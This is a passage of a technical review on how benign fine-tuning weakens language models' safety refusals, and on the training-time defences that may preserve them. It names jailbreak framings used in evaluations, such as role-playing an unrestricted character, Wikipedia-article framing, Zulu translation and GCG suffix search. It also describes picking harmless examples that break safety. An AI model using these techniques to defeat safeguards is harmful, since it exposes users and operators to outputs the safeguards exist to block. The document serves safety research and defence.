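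*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) comes closest to comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA to train models on another model's answers, hoping the models would resist jailbreaks in many languages, but they became easier to jailbreak. The same happened with full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. The lender can therefore use LoRA to save money without a known loss of robustness, but it can't assume that LoRA will preserve the model's refusals.

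### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate may matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which first demonstrated the loss of robustness, includes a controlled test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, the model gave highly harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. The table shows this share after one pass over Alpaca at two learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples averaged for each update).

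| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the share of highly harmful answers at every batch size. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut that share by a quarter to a third, perhaps because one pass through the data then includes only an eighth as many updates.

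*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found a similar pattern with harmless examples chosen for how much they damage safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Guo and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 with batches of 20, so their results probably show full fine-tuning close to its most harmful.

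In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that a low learning rate can limit the damage to safety without stopping the model from learning the task. They attribute much of the damage to badly chosen settings, not to an unavoidable trade-off between safety and usefulness. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps carefully, they reduced unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5% while keeping the models useful. They detected unsafe responses by matching keywords, which often misjudges individual answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Finding good settings takes several training runs, each followed by a safety test, but the final run takes no more compute than one with badly chosen settings.

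### More passes and more examples

Training for longer does little extra damage. In the 2023 experiments, the share of highly harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, with all weights trained, the share was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. Hawkins and colleagues found that training for three or five passes instead of one rarely changed the results much in English. In some other languages, the models gave fewer harmful answers after more passes, which the team suspects reflected declining ability. In the jailbreak-prevention study, losses were similar after one to five passes, with an occasional jump in invalid answers.

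Not all studies agree. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites an earlier study by Lyu and colleagues in which harmful answers generally increased with the number of passes. But the first pass usually causes most of the reduction in safety, so a company that stops there saves computing time without gaining much protection. It may also get a less accurate model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models were generally most accurate after the fifth and last pass, and by then their harmful answers had usually become less common again.

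The effect of dataset size depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had done nearly all its damage after 100 examples. A version of Llama safety-tuned with preference training gave harmful answers to 67.0% of harmful requests after 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000. LoRA did little or no damage at 100 examples, but the damage grew as the team added data. A lender with a few thousand loan files therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from a small LoRA trial and has to test the model trained on the full set.

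These experiments don't separate the number of examples from the number of updates. Guo and colleagues always made five passes over the data, so increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 also increased the number of updates in the LoRA runs from about 20 to nearly 800. Extra passes also add updates, but they did little harm in most studies, which hints that the variety of the examples matters too. Training on 100 and on 5,000 examples for the same number of updates would test this.

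### Training objectives

Companies can also change the objective, the formula that training tries to minimise. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six:

- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each example answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training, with pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training.
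- Conditional fine-tuning puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, and the company keeps using a tag after training.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour, such as faulty reasoning, to half of the training prompts. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the request and not to show it otherwise.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

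In the notation of the paper, ORPO minimises

supervised loss − λ log σ(Δ)

where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The second term is large when the model favours the rejected answer and shrinks towards zero as it comes to favour the preferred one. The weight λ, which the team set to 0.05, controls how much this matters compared with learning the task.

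The team fine-tuned five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with two to nine billion parameters each, using LoRA at the same rank and learning rate. The data covered school maths, engineering, cybersecurity and legal reasoning, in amounts from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The team then tested each fine-tuned model with five ready-made jailbreaks, such as asking it to play an unrestricted character, write a Wikipedia article on the forbidden subject, or translate the request into Zulu before answering.

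At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the choice of training objective made almost no difference to attack success. Clear differences began to appear at about 200,000 tokens, and by 400,000 the results depended more on the objective and less on the model family. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO became vulnerable fastest. If a loan file and its decision took 500 tokens, 400 files would reach 200,000 tokens, so a lender with a few thousand files would have well over the amount of data at which the objective could matter.

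For Llama-3.1-8B trained on 800,000 tokens of maths, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, at 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 0.6 points higher, at 9.3%, and maths accuracy was 13.5 points higher, at 73.5%. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data.

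Their averages support this advice less strongly than their conclusions suggest. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all amounts of training data. The margins of error are 1.0 to 1.6 points for maths and 1.7 to 1.9 for the other subjects.

| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal reasoning | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
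| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

For legal reasoning, the subject closest to compliance work, the six objectives differ by at most half a point, well within the margin of error. In maths, supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest rate, although the paper describes it as consistently more vulnerable. Inoculation prompting does worse than supervised fine-tuning in both maths and engineering. Averaging results across small and large amounts of data would hide a difference that appears only with large amounts, but it would not normally reverse the order.

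The KL-regularised result is also odd, since penalising drift from the starting model should preserve its behaviour. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to help. The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but if the code did the same, training would have rewarded drift.

ORPO's result in maths looks more reliable, but the objective may not fully explain it. The team included unsafe responses among the rejected answers for ORPO and DPO, so both objectives had safety examples that supervised fine-tuning lacked. DPO gained little from these examples, so they alone don't explain ORPO's advantage. A fairer test would add safety examples to the supervised fine-tuning data as well.

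The team also gave the models questionnaires on traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. With 400,000 tokens or more, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty did not measurably change. So a method can make a model harder to jailbreak without preventing other changes in its behaviour.

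### Which harmless data do damage

Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety training far more than others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights most resembled that of harmful ones. Training on these raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Methods of this kind can also select safer data, but they don't give a company a plain description of what to look for in its files.

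*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Accidental Misalignment*) searched for such features. The researchers used LoRA to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets. Four were harmless: Alpaca and smaller sets on engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers stopped each run at the same training error to keep the amount of learning comparable. They then attacked the models with three programs, including GCG, that search for text which defeats refusals.

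The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to 20.0% after training on engineering data, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after law or cybersecurity data. The two harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. Each attack used only 80 prompts. Across all attacks, the model trained on law gave seven more harmful answers out of 240 than the starting model, a difference that chance could easily produce.

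Seth and colleagues had seen refusals fall by 28 points after training the same model on legal data. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Seth and colleagues counted refusals of mostly plain requests, while Pandey and colleagues counted successful attacks. Pandey and colleagues also used only 500 legal examples. When they tested 400 plain requests, training on any of their four harmless datasets added at most three harmful answers.

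The team next correlated 13 dataset features with attack success. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and −1 that they always move in opposite directions.

| Feature of the dataset | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | 0.71 |
| More toxic language in the prompts | 0.71 |
| More toxic language in the answers | 0.70 |
| More varied vocabulary in the prompts | 0.61 |
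| More positive tone in the prompts | −0.66 |
| More varied vocabulary in the answers | −0.71 |

The paper reports all six correlations as statistically significant, but the calculation probably overstates the evidence. The significance levels correspond to 18 data points, presumably six datasets times three attacks. But each dataset has only one average answer length, so only six points are independent. With six points, chance would produce a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, in either direction, more than one time in ten.

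The link between longer answers and higher attack success also depends on the two harmful datasets, which contain both toxic language and long answers and did by far the most damage. Among the engineering, Alpaca and legal datasets, attack success rose slightly as answers got shorter. Average answers were 65, 56 and 46 tokens long, and attack success was 20.0%, 20.4% and 21.7%, respectively. These differences are too small to show that short answers are dangerous, but they give a lender no reason to shorten its loan explanations.

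Pandey and colleagues describe some of their results as causal, based on a mediation analysis. This statistical method divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Their intermediate variable was the change in the model's internal states during training, and it accounted for 93% of the estimated effect of toxic prompts. But the method identifies causes only if no other difference between the datasets affects the outcome. That condition isn't met here, because two of the datasets train the model to answer harmful requests, so the evidence remains correlational.

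A causal test changes one feature of a dataset and keeps the rest fixed. Hawkins and colleagues varied the language by translating the same examples, and Choudhari and Singh varied the personal details in customer messages. Nobody seems to have run such a test on answer length, tone or vocabulary.

### Accuracy and robustness in image models

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness has been studied in more detail in image models. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked 231 image classifiers through training, using seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets. Its attack changes a picture's pixels very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. On Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 categories, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near update 400 and then fell to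 about 10%. On a combined score for accuracy and robustness, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets used for attacks. It also beat training only the final layer on four of the five, so training as little of the model as possible isn't the safest choice either. These results are a reason to measure robustness throughout the training of language models too, because the most accurate version may not be the most robust. The trade-off itself may not apply to language models. An image classifier's robustness starts low and has to develop during fine-tuning, whereas a safety-tuned language model starts with robustness that fine-tuning can destroy. Jailbreaks also target behaviour outside the new task, so a model could learn to judge loans better without becoming easier to jailbreak.

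### Cost and robustness of each choice

| Choice | Effect on cost | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Much less memory and storage | Less damage, especially with little data; untested against jailbreaks at equal task performance |
| ASAM | About twice the computation per update | Softens the loss at 100 examples; little effect at 5,000 unless the model has had extra safety training |
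| Lower learning rate | None for the final run, but finding a good rate takes several runs | Cutting it from 0.00005 to 0.00002 roughly halved highly harmful answers |
| Larger batches | More memory per update, or more steps to combine smaller batches | A quarter to a third fewer highly harmful answers with batches of 128 than with 16 |
| More passes over the data | Computing time rises in proportion | Usually little change or a slight recovery; one earlier study found more harm |
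| More training examples | More data to prepare and more computing time | Little further damage with full fine-tuning, growing damage with LoRA |
| ORPO | The company must supply pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Lowest attack success in maths, at some cost in accuracy; no clear benefit in law |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none | Reported benefit with large amounts of data, but not visible in the maths and engineering averages |
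| KL penalty | Extra computation to compare the model with a reference model | No clear benefit against jailbreaks; prevented the measured drift in personality traits |
| Avoiding toxic language or long answers in the data | Screening or rewriting the files | Correlational evidence only, which depends on two openly harmful datasets |

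## Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

A low learning rate or a short LoRA run limits how much training changes all of a model's behaviours, including the one the company wants to change. To protect refusals specifically, a company can also add safety examples to its training data or leave out risky examples, which works even through a developer's fine-tuning service. The other techniques change the training calculation, so they generally require an open-weight model.

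### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The simplest technique is to add examples of safe behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. If these make up a share ρ of the training examples, training minimises, on average,

(1 − ρ) × task loss + ρ × safety loss

A lender with 4,000 loan files that wants a 5% share needs about 210 safety examples, and training takes about 5% longer.

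The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes early experiments in which a few safety examples made fine-tuned models much safer without making them less useful. It also warns that protective methods can fail when the learning rate is too high or training goes on too long.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, where they compared one such recipe, SafeInstr, with their own method. They trained Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks and sent it plain harmful requests. SafeInstr cut the average share of harmful answers from 66.0% to 23.4%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.9% to 29.4%. A small set of safety examples should not more than halve a model's maths accuracy. The other four rival methods also lowered this model's maths accuracy by at least 21 points,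 so the team may have tuned its rivals less carefully than its own method.

The kind of safety example probably matters as much as the number. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, started with 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the doctors' answers as reasonably safe for patients, so this apparently benign dataset contained a lot of risky advice. The same model rewrote 45,000 answers to remove the risks while keeping the advice useful, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten answers.

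The team then mixed a safety set, mostly such rewritten answers, with 50,000 unscreened exchanges. It varied the share of safety examples and kept the number of training steps fixed. The table shows how often a language model judged the answers to risky patient questions to be safe, and a score for general medical quality.

| Share of safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: medical quality | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: medical quality |
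|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7% | 20.5 | 71.9% | 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2% | 20.1 | 82.6% | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Medical quality hardly changed, even when every example came from the safety set. These examples were helpful answers to ordinary questions, so they taught the task as well as safe behaviour. Refusals teach a model nothing about its task, and a dataset that was half refusals would probably make it refuse far too often. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which excessive safety training had this effect, but they did not measure over-refusal.

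A lender could limit over-refusal by pairing each refusal in the training data with a similar, lawful request that gets a full answer. Scale AI did this when it trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline unlawful profiling, with almost no loss of lawful work. The lender would also need examples of properly reasoned loan decisions.

### Penalising departure from the starting model

Safety examples teach chosen answers. A company can instead train the model to keep answering certain prompts as the starting model does, by minimising

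task loss + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p₀ ln(p₀/p) over all these tokens, measures how far p is from p₀. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The company chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that the starting model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time. If training lowers this to 97%, the divergence is

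0.98 ln(0.98/0.97) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.03) ≈ 0.002

If training lowers the probability of refusal from 98% to 97%, the divergence is about 0.00194. If training lowers it from 98% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.153. The second drop is 18 times as large as the first, but the penalty is almost 80 times as large. The model can therefore change slightly with little penalty, while a collapse in refusals is penalized heavily.

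The company has to run the starting model on the same prompts, which adds computation. With LoRA it doesn't need a second copy in memory, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model. Applying the penalty to harmful requests targets the refusals, whereas applying it to loan files holds back the learning the lender wants. In either case, the penalty preserves the starting model's faults along with its refusals.

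Results so far range from strong protection when Qi and colleagues trained on summaries to no clear benefit when Vennemeyer and colleagues tested a very weak penalty.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, apply the penalty selectively. A judge model, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, estimates the risk of each batch of training data. The penalty keeps the model close to a safe reference on risky batches, and the model trains normally on the rest. The method lowered attack success rates in several model families without hurting task performance. It may help less with harmless files, because a judge might rate every batch of loan files as safe, including the ones that do the most damage.

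### Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning

An ordinary KL penalty only compares the models as they are at that moment. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* describes a stricter version, SAFT, which also requires agreement when something disturbs the trained model. In outline, training minimises

task loss + λ × max KL(p₀ ‖ p_δ) + γ × Σ w (h − h₀)²

In the second term, δ is a small disturbance and p_δ gives the trained model's probabilities under it. The training program uses projected gradient descent to search for the disturbance that maximizes the divergence between the two models. It takes several small steps to increase the divergence, shrinking the disturbance whenever it exceeds the allowed size. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting divergence. Each search step needs another forward and backward pass, so three steps would make an update take roughly four times as much computation.

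The third term, RepAnchor, penalises changes in the internal states h of the layers that drift most. Its weights w come from centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of internal states have the same geometry.

The table shows attack success rates after benign fine-tuning in medicine and finance. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 4.5%.

| Protection during training | Medicine | Finance |
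|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise, which adds noise to internal states | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| SAP, which uses a learned safety probe | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| Vaccine, which perturbs internal states | 99% | 94% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0% | 2.0% |

In code, SAFT with RepAnchor had a harmful-answer rate of 2.5%. The finance results matter most to a lender, because unprotected training did severe damage there and none of the four rival methods repaired much of it. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, so the test probably had 200 prompts. In that case, the starting model would have given nine harmful answers and the protected models between four and eight. The protected models were therefore about as safe as the starting model, but the differences are too small to conclude that they were safer.

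The protection did not hurt coding performance. The protected model solved 78.0% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 72.0% for the model trained without protection. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference is about ten problems and could be due to chance.

Most of the damage from unprotected training occurred within the first 50 to 250 steps. The model's answers changed, but its internal states hardly did, with a similarity score that stayed above 0.988 on average. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. It also suggests that the KL term, which acts on the output, does more to protect refusals than the penalty on internal states.

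### Removing the part of an update that opposes safety

A penalty pulls against the task throughout training. Gradient projection interferes only when the two conflict. At each step, the training program calculates a task gradient g from the company's data and a safety gradient s from a batch of safety examples. A small step of size η against g changes the safety loss by approximately

−η (g · s)

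If g · s is positive or zero, the step does no harm to safety and goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the step raises the safety loss. The program then looks for the gradient g′ closest to g that satisfies g′ · s = 0. The shortest correction runs along s, so g′ = g + μs for some number μ. Substituting this into the condition gives g · s + μ(s · s) = 0, and therefore

g′ = g − [(g · s) / (s · s)] s

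Take a model with two weights, where g = (4, 1) and s = (−1, 2). Their product is −4 + 2 = −2, so the two conflict. Since s · s = 5, the corrected gradient is

g′ = (4, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (3.6, 1.8)

and g′ · s = −3.6 + 3.6 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the original update would have lowered the task loss by about 1.70 and raised the safety loss by 0.20. The corrected update lowers the task loss by 1.62 and, to a first approximation, leaves the safety loss alone. Here protection costs about 5% of the progress on the task. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, g′ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that step.

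*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed gradient projection for language models to protect fine-tuning services whose customers might hide harmful examples in their data. The researchers had found that earlier defences weakened sharply as the share of harmful examples grew. When customers don't add harmful examples, the fine-tuning and safety gradients probably conflict less, so the method should interfere less with fine-tuning.

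Calculating a second gradient at every step roughly doubles the computation. Recalculating the safety gradient as the weights change partly answers Springer and colleagues' objection that a single check at the start protects a model only for a while. But the method protects only behaviour that the safety examples represent. The formula is also designed for a plain gradient step. AdamW, a common training algorithm, rescales each number in the gradient separately, which can make a corrected update harm safety again.

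Seth and colleagues tested SafeGrad on honest data and averaged the refusal rates over their seven test sets.

| Model and training data | Starting model | Unprotected training | With SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 89.0% |

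The protected Llama-3.1-8B models also scored 8.9 points higher than the unprotected ones in maths and 10.1 points higher on a professional law exam. But all four protected models refused more than their starting models did. Projection alone should only prevent a loss of refusals, so the training probably also moved the models towards the safety examples, as data mixing does. Some of the extra refusals may be over-refusal, which Seth and colleagues did not report alongside these figures.

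### Constraining internal activations

Each layer of a model multiplies its input h by weights W and applies a simple function f. When training changes both, the layer's output changes by approximately

f′ × (W₀ Δh + ΔW h₀)

where W₀ and h₀ are the values in the starting model, ΔW and Δh are the changes, and f′ is the slope of f. Peng and colleagues conclude that a company has to limit both changes. If it holds the weights of one layer still, altered inputs from earlier layers can still change the output. If it holds the internal states still on a sample of prompts, the weights can still move in ways that affect other prompts. The first half of the argument applies only to partial constraints, because freezing every weight would also freeze every internal state.

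Coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) begins by running harmful prompts through the starting model and recording the inputs to one weight matrix in each protected layer. It then allows only weight changes that have almost no effect on the matrix's outputs for those inputs. For example, if a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts activate only the first, training may freely change the weight on the second input but not the weight on the first. In a real layer, CWAC finds the directions in which the recorded inputs hardly vary and projects every weight update onto them.

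To limit changes to the model's internal states, the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those states into many features, few of which are active at once. The team then selects the 100 features most closely tied to refusing and adds the squared change in those features to the training loss, with a weight of 0.5.

The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over three harmless training tasks.

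| Model | Unprotected | Weight constraint only | Activation constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The paper lists an average of 17.8% for the weight constraint on Llama-2, but its own figures for the three tasks average 14.5%. With that correction, adding the second constraint makes little difference on Llama-2, and the weight constraint worked better alone on Mistral. The combination is clearly better on the other two models. The evidence therefore supports using both constraints on some models, but it doesn't show that one is insufficient in general.

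CWAC adds little time or memory to fine-tuning. A pass over the data took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42, and memory use rose from 44.2 to 46 gigabytes. Training the autoencoder beforehand took longer, about 6.5 hours on one GPU, and used about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the starting model refuses. A company can reuse the autoencoder for every model it trains from the same starting model.

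CWAC's protection also weakens under more intensive fine-tuning. After five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, 68% of answers were harmful with CWAC, compared with 80% without protection. Peng and colleagues mainly tested explicit harmful requests and list stronger jailbreaks as future work.

Hossain and colleagues designed a similar penalty for policy classifiers, some of which had lost much of their measured safety when the team fine-tuned them without protection. They first find 32 directions per layer that best separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original classifier. They then penalise movement along those directions, with greater weight on the more important ones. The penalty is

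Σ (importance × change along the direction)²

summed over directions and layers. The method takes its name, Fisher-weighted, from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a change. But the importance in the formula is just the average squared size of the internal state along each direction, which may not track that response closely.

The penalty's strength, λ, is meant to adapt during training. Every 20 steps, the program measures the angle between the task gradient and the penalty's gradient, then raises λ if they conflict and lowers it if they agree. After smoothing, each check can raise λ by at most 2.5%. Three passes over 2,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 190 steps, which allows nine checks. Even if the gradients conflicted at every check, λ could have risen only from 0.1 to about 0.125, so adapting it can't have contributed much.

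The penalty seems to have worked on WildGuard, lowering its attack success rate after fine-tuning from 17.1% to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. These percentages are consistent with 67, 14 and 36 successes on 392 prompts, so the improvement is too large to be chance. Hossain and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate requests the protected classifier blocked, and it may have become safer partly by blocking more of everything. The penalty also used only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, which leaves out many kinds of violation.

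*Safety Anchor* (2026) challenges the whole approach on the grounds that a large model contains many redundant pathways, so training can bypass a constraint on any part of its interior. The paper proposes constraining the last step of generation instead, which every pathway must pass through. It addresses deliberate attempts to remove a model's safeguards, whereas a lender's training isn't aimed at bypassing them.

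### Choosing training data to limit drift

A company can also choose its training examples more carefully and leave the training calculation unchanged. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this. The company supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that represents the task well, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

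The method first works out the best small change to the weights, Δθ. It maximises the expected improvement on the task, −g · Δθ, subject to two limits:

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The matrix F is the Fisher information. It gives the approximate KL divergence that a weight change causes on the reference prompts, so ρ works as a budget for drift. The second limit keeps the change small enough for the approximation to hold. When both limits bind, the best change points in the direction

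−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and the number α depends on the budget. The formula shrinks the update most in the directions where the reference behaviour is most sensitive.

Suppose a model has two weights and raising either improves task performance equally, but a change in the first causes 25 times as much drift as the same change in the second. The steepest update of length one is (0.71, 0.71), which produces a task gain of 1.41 and a drift of 6.5. With α = 1, the formula gives (0.08, 1.00), which produces a gain of 1.07 and a drift of 0.57, or 76% of the steepest update's gain and 9% of its drift.

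The program then calculates the update that each example in the pool would cause and picks a subset whose combined update is closest to the ideal change. The main computation is one gradient per example, as in other gradient-based selection methods.

Jung and colleagues used the method to choose a quarter of 2,000 medical exam questions for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The model's score on a different medical exam rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 points with four other selection methods. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 with the others. But random selection gained 3.3 points on the medical exam and lost 6.9 on TruthfulQA, so it lost less truthfulness per point gained. Training for a shorter time on random questions might have achieved a similar balance.

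The results were better in programming. With 15% of the pool, SAFE-DRIFT raised the HumanEval score by 13.2 points, about as much as random selection did. The model also drifted less and learned the task better than when reference examples made up 10% or 20% of the training data. Adding a KL penalty to two other selection methods also reduced drift, but generally lowered accuracy.

The drift budget also limits the harm in principle. If the average divergence on the reference prompts is D, the average probability of any chosen set of bad answers can rise by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.0002 therefore limits the rise to one percentage point. But the medical experiment used a budget of 1, which would allow a rise of 71 points. That limit is too loose to be a useful guarantee, so a budget of that size is only a setting to tune.

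In these experiments, the method protected truthfulness, general knowledge and freedom from social bias, not refusals. A lender could put harmful requests and jailbreaks in the reference set, but nobody has yet shown how well that works. Like a KL penalty, the method preserves the starting model's behavior, including its faults.

The selection method of Shi and colleagues, also from November 2026, can improve on the starting model because it uses examples of good answers as its guide. It is bilevel, meaning that it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on weighted candidate examples. The outer one chooses the weights so that the resulting model does well on the answers that clinicians have reviewed. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every choice of weights, so the program alternates between two small steps:

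1. It updates the model on one reviewed example and one weighted candidate.
2. It lowers the candidate's weight if the model predicts its answer poorly.

A model repeatedly trained on safe answers predicts unsafe ones poorly, so unsafe candidate examples gradually lose weight. An extra term prevents a few examples from holding most of the total weight. With SEAL, an earlier method, the top 5% of examples held 42% of the weight in one test, and the extra term reduced this to 13%.

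The team built a pool of 25,000 medical examples, a fifth of them deliberately risky, and had each method keep 80%. Llama-3.1-8B then gave safe answers to 69.3% of patient questions with the new method, 64.7% with SEAL, 62.9% with random selection and 57.3% when trained on the whole pool. Random selection doesn't target risky examples, yet it scored 5.6 points higher than training on the whole pool, so either shorter training helped or the results vary by several points from run to run. The new method's 4.6-point lead over SEAL is therefore uncertain, while its 12-point lead over the whole pool is more convincing. The test was also easier than real use, because the share each method kept exactly matched the share of safer examples, which a company wouldn't know in practice.

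Selection and training for Llama took 7.3 hours in total on one graphics processor. The clinicians' time would cost far more, because reviewing 25,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 830 hours. A lender would need compliance officers to do the same for loan decisions, although a smaller set of answers might be enough.

### Conflicting results for Vaccine

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that Vaccine raised attack success after benign fine-tuning from 14% to 99% in medicine and from 81% to 94% in finance. By contrast, Seth and colleagues credit a method they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine" with some of the best results of any protection applied during training, including the 93.6% refusal rate after legal training.

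The label "SafeGrad/Vaccine" probably accounts for the contradiction. SafeGrad and Vaccine are different methods: elsewhere in the paper, Seth and colleagues describe SafeGrad as gradient surgery and Vaccine as a perturbation of internal states, and their software has a separate training program for Vaccine. The results table has a column headed only "SafeGrad", and its figure for legal training is the one given in the text for "SafeGrad/Vaccine". The slash most likely joins the names of two separate methods, as it does in "LookAhead/Booster". The strong results would then come from SafeGrad's gradient projection, and the paper contains no separate result for Vaccine. If the team did combine the two methods, SafeGrad's safety examples would have supplied the information about refusals that Vaccine lacks on benign data.

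*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) presents its method as a form of safety tuning that prepares a model for later fine-tuning by users. During training, the method disturbs the model's internal states in the direction that most increases the training loss, then teaches the model to answer correctly despite the disturbance. If the training data are harmful requests paired with refusals, the model learns to keep refusing even if its internal states shift. The same process would teach it to keep answering medical questions if it were trained on those instead, because nothing in the calculation refers to refusals.

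This explains why Vaccine gave no protection, but not why it did so much harm. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, the disturbance pushes the internal states towards harmful behaviour when the data contain no harmful examples. The disturbance might also have been strong enough to damage the model in general. If the judge counted every response without a refusal as a success, garbled text would also have raised the success rate. Someone could test these possibilities by running the separate Vaccine program on medical data at several disturbance strengths, alongside SafeGrad, and reading the answers.

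SAP failed for a related reason. It adjusts training using a probe trained to detect harmful content, but the probe never activates on benign data, so the adjustments are arbitrary. A defence that works against malicious training data may therefore do nothing for a company that fine-tunes on benign data, or may make its model worse.

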